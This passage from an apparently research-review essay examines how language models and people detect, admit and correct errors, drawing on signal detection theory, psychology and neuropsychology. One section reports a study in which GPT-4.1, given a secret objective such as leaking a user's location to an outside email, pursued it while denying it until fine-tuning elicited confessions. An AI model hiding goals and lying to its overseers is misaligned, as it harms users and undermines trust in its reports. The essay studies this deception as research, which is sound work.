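| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 64.5% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve verification, but learning to verify improves problem solving. Results for the two smaller models support the first half of that conclusion. Results for the largest do not, since training it to solve problems improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training it to judge (5.0 points). The asymmetry may therefore weaken as models get larger, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Chen and colleagues also report only one figure for each version, with no indication of how much it would vary between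 training runs, a serious gap given the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

Overall accuracy is also an imperfect measure of detection because it depends on both sensitivity and the criterion, meaning how readily the model reports an error. The 1.5B model began below 50%, so some of its large improvement may have come from losing a bias towards the wrong verdict, or from learning to give a clear verdict.

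For the other half of the claim, the table shows that models trained to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve. An experiment with the 1.5B model suggests that training on solving had helped very little, which makes this result less remarkable. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among repeated solutions on four of the problem sets, and the average accuracies work out at 23.1% before training, 23.4% after training on solving and 25.1% after training on judging. Training on judging therefore seemed to help, but only by about two points.

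The improvement may not have come from better detection either. In the training Chen and colleagues describe, the model judged the answer to a question without seeing the reasoning behind it. An obvious way to do this is to solve the problem again and compare the results. If the model did this, training on judging included practice at solving. The transfer would then show that the two tasks overlap, as expected if both abilities need much of the same mathematics.

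Models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think these models recheck their work only when they detect a possible error. The brevity could also carry over from writing verdicts, or training on solving could make models write more than they need to.

A more direct test of correction used 1,545 problems with partly written solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The 7B model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the original model, while training on solving helped only marginally. Training detection may therefore also improve correction, although a model could also reach the right answer by ignoring the faulty steps and starting again.

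The model's verdicts also became useful in voting. Combining the majority vote with the 1.5B model's judgments of each solution raised accuracy on three of the four sets for the version trained to judge. For the other versions, adding the judgments made little difference or lowered accuracy. One of the gains, from 3.3% to 6.7% on a competition with 30 problems, amounts to one more problem solved.

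Alternating between the two kinds of training produced the most accurate 1.5B and 7B models. Compared with training on solving alone, it raised average accuracy by 2.5 points for the 1.5B model and 1.4 points for the 7B model. The study covers only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

Other researchers have trained error admission itself. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning made models retract many more wrong factual answers, but their tests used questions like those in the training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested transfer to a much less similar task: whether models trained to admit factual errors would also admit to having a secret goal.

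Their training set had 770 examples, made from 385 school-level questions that each appeared twice, once with a right answer from the model and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave false answers 39% of the time and correctly reported whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

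They then gave the model long tasks and a hidden objective, such as booking flights only on a particular expensive airline or sharing a user's location with an outside email address. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is not shown to the user, included the objective and an instruction to keep it secret. A control version had no hidden objective. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had one.

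They scored its replies with the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted, with precision, the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, the average F1 was 0.98, and the model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the control cases. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. This held on three of the four tasks even when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use.

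The training almost certainly changed the model's willingness to answer truthfully and not its knowledge, because the objective was written in its prompt and the original model pursued it successfully while denying that it existed. Signal detection theory leads to the same conclusion. When the evidence separates two cases almost perfectly, as an explicit instruction does, changing only the criterion for admitting an objective can take a model from admitting nothing to admitting nearly everything, with hardly any false confessions.

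Two variations on the training support this view. In one, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, not on making the errors. The model then revealed no details of its objectives on any task, and on two tasks it admitted much less often that it had an objective. Practice at labelling false statements was evidently not enough for the training to transfer. In the other variation, the training prompts told the model to answer falsely, which made the errors more like its own, and the transfer partly returned.

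The other variation used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers trained the model to correctly call these answers false, most of the transfer disappeared. When they trained it to call them true and to reject the right answers, much of the transfer came back. The practice of reporting what the model believed, even when the belief was wrong, apparently carried over to the hidden objectives. However, Li and colleagues inferred the model's beliefs from its consistency, and models can sometimes detect that an answer they give consistently is doubtful.

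Another explanation is that the fine-tuned model had become less likely to follow the system prompt. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The system prompt also told the model to keep its objective secret, so some of the confessions may be failures to follow that instruction. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the drop is small compared with the change in confessions and the model still pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before. It would not have done so if it were ignoring the system prompt in general.

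The fine-tuned model could also report on work it had not done. When Li and colleagues questioned it about tasks the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it revealed much more than the original model did, though less than it revealed about its own tasks. It could do this by reading the instructions in the transcript. Li and colleagues did not test a model that had acquired an objective through training, which would have no such instructions to read and could confess the objective only if it could recognise it in itself.

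## The same separations in people

Researchers can train a model on one ability and measure what happens to the others, but psychologists can't do this with people, so they look for tasks, tricks and brain injuries that separate noticing an error from reporting or repairing it. Much of this work goes back to *Errors and error correction in choice reaction tasks*, a 1966 paper by Patrick Rabbitt. He found that people who pressed the wrong key in response to a signal often corrected themselves very quickly, without anyone telling them they had made an error. By 1967, he had distinguished the mechanism that detects an error from those that then correct it immediately or adjust later behaviour to prevent another.

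### Errors that people correct without noticing

People can correct an error quickly without being aware of it. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) tested this with 15 students at the University of Amsterdam in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*. Each student looked at the centre of a screen until a white circle flashed to one side, and then had to look to the opposite side as fast as possible. A flash attracts the eyes automatically, so people often look the wrong way first. One second after the flash, a cross showed where their eyes should be, and they pressed the space bar only if they thought they had looked towards the flash. An eye tracker recorded where they had actually looked.

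| Type of trial | Share of trials | Time from flash to first movement | Time from error to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 323 ms | |
| Error, reported | 7.4% | 194 ms | 314 ms |
| Error, not reported | 11.2% | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Correct, but reported as an error | 1.5% | | |

The students reported only about 40% of their errors, but their eyes moved back in the right direction after about 97% of them. They also corrected the unreported errors sooner than the reported ones. So they could correct an error without admitting it, and apparently without being aware of it.

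The correction may not have required any detection. The wrong movement is a reflex, while the instructed one takes longer to prepare. When an error went unreported, the corrective movement began about 400 ms after the flash, not much later than the 323 ms of an ordinary correct movement. The instructed movement may simply have followed the reflex, whether or not the error was detected. Similarly, a model can fix a wrong answer by solving the problem again.

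The students reported 39.8% of their errors and wrongly reported 1.8% of their correct movements as errors, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about 1.2. These values are rough because they come from averages over 15 people. Like Gemma on trivia, the students had a high threshold for reporting an error, so they could detect errors better than their reports suggest.

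Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also used scalp electrodes to measure two voltage changes that follow errors. The *error negativity* is a sharp dip that peaks about 80 ms after a wrong response. The *error positivity* is a slower rise, which they measured between 200 and 400 ms after the response. The dip followed both reported and unreported errors, with no reliable difference in size (p = 0.28), but the rise was much larger after reported errors (p < 0.003).

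The students slowed down only after errors they reported. On correct trials immediately after a reported error, they took an average of 349 ms to move their eyes, compared with 321 ms after an unreported one. Rabbitt had proposed that people slow down deliberately after an error, which would mean that they don't slow down after errors they miss.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues inferred two monitoring processes from these results. An early process, based on signals within the brain, detects the wrong movement without making the person aware of it. A later process, perhaps based on feedback from the eyes, accompanies awareness and may help adjust behaviour.

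### How firm the two signals are

The lack of a significant difference among 15 people does not establish that the early signal was equally strong after both kinds of error, but the sizes of the errors do support that conclusion. Unreported errors were slightly smaller movements (7.8 degrees on average, compared with 8.7), and most earlier research had linked smaller errors to a weaker early signal, so the comparison may underestimate the signal after unreported errors.

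The meaning of "unaware" is harder to settle. The students could only press the key or not press it, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been partly aware of an error but decided not to report it. They suggest such trials could explain why a small late signal remained after unreported errors. If awareness comes in degrees, the late signal may vary with how aware the student was, and the key press may show only whether the student was aware enough to report the error.

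Earlier evidence came from situations where people were less likely to notice an error. In an experiment by Vidal and colleagues, people sometimes briefly tensed the muscles of the wrong hand before pressing the correct key. These near-errors produced the early signal but not the late one. Kaiser and colleagues found that hypnosis almost eliminated the late signal in highly susceptible people but left the early one unchanged. Both results fit the proposed separation, although neither experiment asked people after each response whether they had noticed an error.

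O'Connell et al. (2007) used a task with manual responses to check that the finding was not peculiar to eye movements. According to *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, 2025), theirs is one of several experiments in which the late signal was larger after errors that people reported. The early signal is more disputed. Most studies have found that awareness doesn't affect it, but some have found that it does.

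Dumsky's own result is the reverse case, in which people are aware of an error without the early signal. Together with the Amsterdam result, it forms a double dissociation between the early signal and awareness. It also counts against the idea that people become aware of an error only when the early signal is strong enough. However, scalp electrodes pick up only some of the brain's activity, so early detection may have happened even when no signal was recorded.

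The early signal also depends on what a person knows. One explanation is that the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the muscles with the response it identifies as correct after processing the stimulus further. If the person has misread the stimulus, the comparison will be wrong. In an experiment by Scheffers and Coles, which Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe, people identified letters that were hard to see and rated their confidence in each response. The early signal was large after correct responses that they felt sure were wrong, and small after wrong responses that they felt sure were right.

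Psychologists distinguish *slips*, in which a person knows the right action but does something else, from *mistakes*, in which the intention itself is wrong. Looking towards the flash is a slip. When a model names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one, the error is closer to a mistake, and nothing in this research suggests that a fast internal comparison would catch it. Gemma 2 2B's arithmetic errors are closer to slips, since probes could often decode the correct sum from its activations just before it wrote a wrong one.

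### Typists who trust the screen

In the eye-movement task, people who did not report an error also did not slow down after it. Skilled typists, however, can slow down after an error and still report that they typed correctly. Logan and Crump showed this in 2010, in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, by secretly changing what typists saw on the screen. The computer sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word and sometimes corrected a real error before the typist saw it.

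Logan and Crump compared the typists' reports with the timing of their keystrokes. The table shows the general pattern.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Slowed afterwards | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Error |
| Wrong | Right (secretly corrected) | Yes | Correct |
| Right | Wrong (secretly inserted) | No | Error |

The last two rows form a double dissociation within the same people doing the same task. Typists whose errors were secretly corrected on the screen slowed as they would after an error but took credit for the correct word, whereas they accepted the blame for errors inserted on the screen but did not slow. Logan and Crump concluded that typing has two monitoring loops, an inner one that follows the fingers and an outer one that follows the words on the screen.

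Believing the screen is usually sensible, because it normally shows exactly what the fingers did. A typist who half felt a slip and then saw the right word could reasonably conclude that there had been no slip. The inaccurate reports therefore show that a report can depend on different evidence from the adjustment that follows an error. They do not show that typists were hiding errors they knew about, or that they had felt nothing.

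Slowing is also an unreliable sign of awareness. It followed reported errors in the eye-movement task, but in typing it followed actual errors, whatever the typist reported. The causes may differ, since a skilled typist's fingers may pause automatically, while someone who knows they have looked the wrong way may decide to be more careful. A change in behaviour after an error shows that some process registered the error, but more evidence is needed to identify that process.

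### Errors that writers could fix but do not find

Correcting a text takes longer than moving the eyes back, and it requires knowledge as well as control. *Error-Correction in Text* (Plumb et al., 1994) distinguishes errors that writers leave because they miss them (a processing deficit) from errors they leave because they don't know how to fix them (a knowledge deficit). Plumb and colleagues planted errors in two texts and compared how many of the errors high school and college students corrected under three conditions.

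The main obstacle for both age groups was finding the errors. The students often had the knowledge to correct an error but did not use it to find one. Plumb and colleagues suggest the students may have lacked strategies for finding errors, lacked motivation, or misunderstood what the task required. Any of these could cause poor performance even in someone able to detect errors.

Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, measured error detection and error correction separately. In the first session, participants looked for errors of spelling, grammar and meaning in a text. In the second, they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises. Each error could fall into one of four groups, depending on whether the person had detected it and whether they could correct it.

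For grammar and meaning, knowing how to correct an error was necessary but not sufficient for detecting it. Participants generally detected only errors they could correct, and they missed some of those. For spelling, this knowledge may have been sufficient as well as necessary. This is a one-way dissociation, and it would not be visible in a person's score for correcting the original text. For example, if someone can correct 16 of 20 errors in the exercises but finds only 8 of those 16 in the text, the 12 errors left in the text would consist of 4 they couldn't fix and 8 they could have fixed but didn't find.

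Many experiments on models show a different pattern. Gemma, for example, often flagged trivia errors that it could not correct. The kind of error may explain the difference. A reader usually has to know the right form of a verb to notice a wrong one, but can doubt an answer about a capital city without knowing the right city. Detection may therefore depend on the ability to correct in some tasks but not others, for both people and models.

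The other half of the pattern is closer to what Tyen and colleagues found with PaLM 2, where much of the difficulty was also in locating errors. Neither comparison is exact, because these readers were checking for errors planted by researchers, while PaLM 2's errors were its own.

In their second experiment, Hacker and colleagues tried to improve detection. Some participants answered questions about the text's meaning, others answered questions about its surface features, and a third group answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many errors of meaning as the third group, but detection of spelling and grammatical errors did not change.

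The questions seem to have made people use knowledge they already had, much as adding "is" after an answer made Llama retract more of its errors. A greater readiness to mark anything as wrong is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have led people to detect more spelling and grammatical errors. The surface questions helped as much as the questions about meaning, which suggests that closer attention mattered more than the particular check the questions prompted.

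### Speakers with aphasia

People with *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage, make many more speech errors than other people and catch some of them, which lets researchers test how speakers monitor what they say. According to the standard account, the perceptual loop, speakers check their own speech with the system they use to understand other people. If so, someone who has trouble understanding speech should also have trouble noticing their own errors.

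Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, argue that this account cannot explain a double dissociation between understanding language and detecting one's own speech errors in people with aphasia. Some understand speech well but miss many of their own errors, while others understand speech poorly but catch theirs.

They proposed that speakers instead detect errors from conflict within word production. Suppose someone is naming a picture of a cat. If "cat" is much more active in their mind than "dog", there is little conflict and the word is probably right. If the two are almost equally active, conflict is high, which is a sign that the wrong word may come out. Brain damage can make this sign less useful by weakening the connections that normally favour the right word. Conflict is then high even when the person says the right word, so it no longer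 distinguishes errors well.

This account predicts that detection fails where production does. People with weak connections between meanings and words should miss more errors of meaning, such as saying "dog" for "cat", while those with weak connections between words and sounds should miss more errors of sound. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (Roelofs, 2020) reports that Nozari and colleagues found this pattern. Detection was therefore separate from comprehension but closely tied to the ability to produce the right word.

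Roelofs, who defends the comprehension-based account, objects to how the researchers measured detection. They counted an error as detected if the person rejected the word ("dog … no") or tried to replace it ("dog … cat"). In their examples, people did this after saying the wrong word aloud, so the speakers could have detected the error by hearing it. The conflict account concerns monitoring inside the production process, before the speaker hears anything.

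A person's threshold for reporting errors also complicates the evidence. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020), a reply to Roelofs, Nozari points out that her account predicts a link between production and monitoring only if speakers try to avoid rejecting correct words. A shift in their threshold alone could change that link. She concludes that a positive correlation supports her account but its absence does not refute it. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test without a separate measure of the threshold.

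*Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* raises the possibility that some patients were aware of their errors but chose not to comment on them. A low detection rate in a study that relies on spoken comments could therefore reflect either low awareness or a reluctance to speak. The same ambiguity arises when a model does not retract a wrong answer.

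One improvement is to score rejection and repair separately. In *The Timing of Spontaneous Detection and Repair of Naming Errors in Aphasia*, Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz (2017) gave 12 people with aphasia a 615-item naming test twice, in separate sessions, and recorded whether they rejected a wrong word ("no, not that") or attempted a repair. Someone who only rejects the word admits the error without correcting it, while someone who attempts a repair starts to correct the error but may never say outright that the first word was wrong.

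In *Does naming accuracy improve through self-monitoring of errors?*, a 2016 study of a test with the same design, Schwartz and colleagues asked whether catching an error in one session made the person more likely to name the same picture correctly in the other. Successful repair predicted a correct name in the other session, but detection without repair did not.

This may be because repairing an error helps the person learn the word, or the repair may only show that they already half knew it. To separate these explanations, Schwartz and colleagues also ran the comparison backwards, from the second session to the first. A repair in the second session can't have helped anyone learn in the first, so any link in that direction must reflect how well the person already knew the word. They found links in both directions for all the types of error they studied. The forward link was stronger only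 for errors of meaning, which suggests that repairing these errors also helped people learn.

Much of the difference between errors people repaired and errors they only noticed therefore came from whether they partly knew the right word. Likewise, a model that corrects an error may have more information about the right answer than one that only flags it, rather than a better error detector.

### Denying a paralysed arm

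People with *anosognosia* are unaware of their own deficit, even when it is severe. The best-known form follows a stroke that paralyses one side of the body. A patient with a paralysed left arm may insist that it works normally. Unlike the errors above, the deficit lasts for days or longer, so the patient has many chances to discover it.

Researchers can compare what these patients say about their paralysis with how they approach tasks that normally need two hands. A person lifting a tray with one hand has to hold it near the middle, so a patient who grips one end is acting as though the other hand will lift the opposite side. Cocchini and colleagues used two-handed tasks of this kind in 2010 and found that some patients denied their paralysis but acted as though they had only one usable arm, while others acknowledged it but acted as though they had two.

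The first group suggests that patients can act on information about their paralysis that is missing from what they say. The second group shows that patients can correctly say they are paralysed with little effect on what they do. These patients may be repeating what a doctor told them, or may know about the paralysis but fail to recall it when they reach for the tray. Old habits could produce the same behaviour. Under any of these explanations, the patients' words and actions clearly differ, but their actions alone do not establish what they believe.

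In *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia* (2016), Dean and colleagues assessed awareness of language problems in 48 people with aphasia, both directly, through their ratings of their own difficulties, and indirectly, through how often they corrected their naming errors. The two measures were related to different language and executive abilities (the abilities used to plan and control behaviour). Dean and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the measures as equivalent.

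The two measures may differ partly because rating a difficulty requires a person to judge how well they speak in general, while correcting an error requires them to find the right word at that moment. Someone with aphasia may also be unable to express their awareness in words. The separation is therefore between two measures of awareness, and each can miss awareness that the other would reveal. For similar reasons, a model's general statements about its reliability could fail to match its retractions of particular answers.

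### Hospital teams that report more errors

Patients with anosognosia do not appear to be hiding what they know, but hospital staff may notice an error, know how to correct it and still decide not to report it. Here, admitting errors is separate from making or noticing them, and whether staff admit them depends as much on the group as on the individual.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, examined nursing teams and errors in giving drugs. Teams with better leadership and working relationships tended to have higher recorded error rates, although one would expect them to make fewer errors. Edmondson's explanation was that members of these teams were more willing to discuss and report errors, so more were recorded. A second researcher, who observed the teams without knowing their error rates, also found that they differed in how openly they talked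 about mistakes.

A product like the one for a model's admissions gives the number of recorded errors:

errors recorded = errors made × P(notice) × P(report | notice)

If one ward makes 20 errors in a month, notices 80% of them and reports 75% of those, it records 12. If another ward makes 30 errors, notices 60% and reports a third of those, it records 6. The second ward's record looks twice as good, even though the ward makes more errors and notices a smaller share of them.

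Edmondson's result fits this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody had a complete count of each team's errors. The more open teams could also have made more errors or noticed a larger share of them. Differences in patients and workload could have affected the rates too. The independent observations make willingness to report the most convincing explanation, but they cannot show how much of the difference it accounts for.

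The same reasoning applies when a new version of a model admits more errors than the old one. With an answer key, researchers can at least check whether the new version makes more errors. But records of a model's admissions in ordinary use, like the hospital records, don't include the total number of errors made.

### What carries over to language models

The scoring methods from this research are the easiest part to apply to language models. For each answer, a researcher could record whether the model judges it correct when asked, whether it retracts it unprompted, whether it tries to fix it, and whether the fix works. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's verdicts and revisions for the same answers but did not test unprompted retraction. Adding that test would show whether the errors a model retracts are the ones it would flag or fix, which cannot be established by comparing separate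 experiments.

Researchers could adapt the typing experiment to language models. A researcher can replace a model's answer with another one and let the model continue as if it had written the replacement. The activations at the position just before the answer still carry the model's original prediction, so the model has information about both what it was about to write and what now appears in the text. If its admissions of error depend on the text while some other behaviour depends on the original prediction, the result would resemble the one in typists.

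Placing the answer in a new prompt makes the test closer to the perceptual loop in speech, because the model reads the answer without the activations from the run that produced it. It can still recompute what it would have said.

Evidence from brain injury is harder to apply to language models. A stroke can impair one ability in a person who had both and leave the rest of the brain largely unchanged. A model that detects errors but rarely corrects them has usually not lost the ability to correct them, and may never have acquired it in training. Researchers can disable parts of a model, but they choose which parts, and a part chosen for its effect on one behaviour may also contribute to others they did not test.

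Unlike people, models also lack a shared anatomy. The early and late error signals appear at roughly the same times and places on the scalp in different people, so researchers can look for them in a new group and know what they are measuring. A layer of Gemma has no fixed counterpart in Qwen, and researchers have to train separate probes for each model. A signal just after a model's answer may play a role similar to one of the brain's error signals, but its position does not establish that.

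The comparison between people and models needs the most caution when it concerns reports of errors. People also learn from others how to talk about their errors, and they adjust what they say to their listeners, as the hospital teams did. A model's training data contains many examples of people admitting mistakes, so it can learn the words of an admission without learning when they apply. Later training can change how often it uses those words, as when fine-tuning led GPT-4.1 to confess its hidden objectives. Researchers can rarely change a person's willingness to report errors that much without also changing what the person knows.

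## What a dissociation proves about distinct abilities

Researchers have found many cases, in models and in people, where one performance changes and another stays the same. The argument from such cases to distinct abilities has two premises:

1. One change to a model (in its prompt, training or internal activity) affects how well it does task A but not task B, and another change affects B but not A.
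2. If a single ability lay behind both tasks, no pair of changes could have these effects.

The conclusion is that A and B depend on abilities that are at least partly distinct.

This conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is too strong. Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation", said that "conclusive proof" of a specific function requires one. Davies replies that evidence does not logically guarantee an explanatory theory in any science. A more defensible premise is that distinct abilities explain the results better than the alternatives do. The argument then depends on how well the alternatives explain the results.

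Two abilities are "partly distinct" if each needs something the other doesn't, even if they share a great deal. For example, rejecting 398 as the product of 17 and 24 and finding the correct answer, 408, both take some arithmetic. The question is whether either also needs something of its own.

### One error signal with two thresholds

A model may volunteer few of the errors it can detect because it needs stronger evidence to volunteer an error than to report one when asked. Suppose it has a single internal error signal, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. When a user asks whether an answer is correct, the model rejects the answer if the signal is above 1.0. It volunteers an error only if the signal is above 2.5.

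| | When asked | When volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 69% | 16% |
| Right answers flagged | 16% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion, c | 0.25 | 1.75 |

This model has one signal and is equally sensitive to errors whether or not it is asked about them. Out of 100 wrong answers, it would still reject 69 when asked but only 16 unprompted. The difference of 53 could be mistaken for evidence of a good error detector and a separate, much weaker ability to admit errors.

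Several kinds of data would count against this explanation, most obviously a difference in sensitivity. Suppose the model, unprompted, called 16% of its wrong answers mistaken but also 10% of its right ones. The d' of its admissions would then be about 0.3, far below the 1.5 of its verdicts, and a higher threshold could not explain that difference.

A smaller difference in d' would be less decisive, because the formula assumes that the signal varies equally for right and wrong answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.5 instead of 1, the same signal and thresholds would give a d' of about 1.3 when asked and 1.8 when volunteering. Researchers can check for this by collecting graded confidence instead of a single verdict. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes how to vary the cut-off between high and low confidence and plot, at each cut-off,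 the shares of right and wrong answers that count as high-confidence. If verdicts and admissions share a signal, their results should fall on the same curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a model that estimates both the spread of the evidence and the position of the threshold.

Individual answers provide another test. If both behaviors depend on one signal, the model should also reject, when asked, every answer that it volunteers as wrong. Models' replies vary by chance, so researchers would need several samples per answer. A large group of errors that the model reliably volunteers but reliably approves when asked would be hard to explain with one signal. A reversal between subjects would be hard to explain too. If the model rejects a larger share of its chemistry errors than of its history errors when asked, it should also volunteer a larger share of the chemistry errors, provided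 that its thresholds and the spread of the signal are the same for both subjects.

Yang and Jia's retraction experiments can't settle the question, because they did not measure how well a model's direct verdicts separated wrong answers from right ones. For now, separate thresholds for detecting and admitting errors remain a good explanation of many gaps between the two.

They are a poor explanation of gaps between detection and correction, because an error signal, however strong, does not contain the right answer. When Gemma changed wrong answers on trivia, the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed barely better than guessing. Correction must therefore use something besides the strength of the error signal, though this something may just be knowledge of the subject.

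### Tasks that need different amounts of one resource

A one-way dissociation may mean only that one task is harder than the other. For example, someone with an injured knee may be able to walk normally but not run (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*).

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation, although a double dissociation seems to answer this objection because two tasks can't each be harder than the other. Davies, drawing on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains how. Suppose that detection holds up until a shared resource runs low and then collapses, while correction declines steadily. Two invented models might then score as follows.

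| | Resource available | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 units | 90% | 60% |
| Model Y | 30 units | 15% | 30% |

X scores higher than Y on both detection and correction, as expected with twice the resource. Their results still look like a double dissociation because X is better at detection than correction, while Y shows the reverse. Comparing a model's scores on two tasks is also less informative than comparing a patient's, because patients' scores can be judged against a normal range and models have no such range.

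A crossover, where each of two models beats the other at one task, rules out a single shared resource, as long as having more of that resource never makes either task harder. In one of Tsui's experiments, which comes close to this pattern, fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B better at handling errors in its own text but worse at handling errors in a user's message. A change in one shared resource can't explain both effects. But the training probably made Llama more likely to start a correction and slightly worse at something else, so it would be odd to conclude that it has separate abilities to correct its own errors and users' errors.

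Even a clear crossover is compatible with a lot of overlap between the mechanisms behind two tasks. Davies describes a system with two components that both tasks use, where one task relies more on the first component and the other more on the second. Partial damage to each component separately then produces a double dissociation, although neither component is dedicated to either task. Such a dissociation between detection and correction would still refute the claim that they are one ability, but it would not show that a model has a separate mechanism for each.

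Dunn and Kirsner proposed a test called *reversed association*, which looks for a relationship between performance on two tasks that neither always rises nor always falls. Suppose that under three prompts a model detects 20%, 50% and 80% of its errors and corrects 30%, 60% and 40%. Correction rises with detection and then falls, so no single quantity that always helps each task, or always hurts it, can explain the results. The test needs at least three conditions because any two points fit a line that only rises or only falls.

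*State-trace analysis* develops this idea. Researchers plot the average score on one task against the average score on the other, with one point for each condition, and test whether a single rising or falling curve fits all the points. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used it to re-examine influential evidence for two kinds of reasoning (nine papers) and two systems for learning categories (28 papers), and found that many of the dissociations disappeared.

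In one of the reasoning experiments, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, validity affected their judgments less, and the believability of the conclusion affected them more. This seemed to show a fast, intuitive process alongside a slow, reflective one. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the results with time pressure against those without, the points lay very close to a single rising curve, so people could have been using one impression of how strong each argument was. The original analysis had ruled this out only by assuming that equal changes in that impression produce equal changes in the share of arguments people accept. That is unlikely, because the share can't go below 0% or above 100%.

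Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that the re-analysis was bound to conclude that a single system is enough, and that it had produced no evidence for or against multiple systems. He has a point, because a single curve shows only that one varying quantity could explain the data. Several systems could produce the same curve if they improved and declined together.

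Points on separate curves do not prove that there are two systems either. *State-trace analysis*, a study of simulated neural networks, obtained several curves by changing only the learning rate of one network, which most theorists would consider a single system. *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* argues that the method was designed to find data consistent with variation in one parameter, not to count cognitive systems. A reversed association between a model's detection and correction would therefore be good evidence against a single shared resource, but researchers would still have to find out what else had varied.

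### Double dissociations in a single network

Neural networks, which include language models, have provided direct counterexamples to the strong version of premise 2. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a simulated network that read words aloud through their meanings and, in his view, had no separable components. Damaging it still produced a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract ones, such as "loss".

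Real patients show the same pattern. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria compares two patients with reading problems. One could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read only 13% of abstract words but 67% of concrete ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

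Plaut's network had no such systems. It learned 40 words and represented each one's meaning as a pattern across 98 units, with more active units for concrete words. An extra set of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the right meaning. The network used these units more for concrete words, which had richer patterns, and relied more on the direct route from spelling to meaning for abstract words. Cutting connections on the direct route mostly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete ones.

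Bullinaria thinks a double dissociation still supports inferring some kind of specialisation. The two damaged places contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so he sees the dispute as being about whether to call those places modules. His reply is fair and fits language models well. In the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, a few attention heads in the middle layers compared digits, while the correct sum became readable mainly in later layers. Checking and calculating were partly separate within a single network, though nobody had designed it with a checking module.

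Malharin and colleagues' results are harder to accommodate. They built a simpler network that connected spelling directly to meaning, with no layer in between, and trained ten versions of it on 80 words. They then made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random, giving 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections between spelling and meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but some did worse on concrete words. Damage at a single site therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. Removing connections among the meaning units almost always impaired performance more on concrete words.

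Their standard for a double dissociation was lenient, however, requiring only that some networks did worse on one kind of word and others on the other kind. With 100 networks and random damage, chance alone can produce a few cases of the less common pattern. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make this point about their own simulations, in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who saw only one network from each tail could easily mistake them for evidence of two mechanisms.

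Very small networks are especially prone to such accidents, because a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 units in the middle layer. In the smaller ones, many individual connections contributed more than the total signal reaching an output, because other connections cancelled most of their effect. Removing one of them could therefore change the output drastically. He found that apparent double dissociations turned into one-way dissociations as networks got larger, and that avoiding the problem could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task required.

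Size does not remove every difficulty. Bullinaria also damaged an entire network that had no modules and obtained a strong double dissociation between frequent items that broke the general rule and rare items that followed it. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, and he had let them vary together. A comparison between a model's trivia errors and its arithmetic errors could go wrong in a similar way, since trivia facts differ in how often they appear in the training text and sums follow rules.

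Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each piece of evidence on its merits. He adds that even a one-way dissociation can be informative if it conflicts with a particular theory. For language models, this favours experiments that test a specific claim about mechanism, such as that a model must flag an error before it can repair it.

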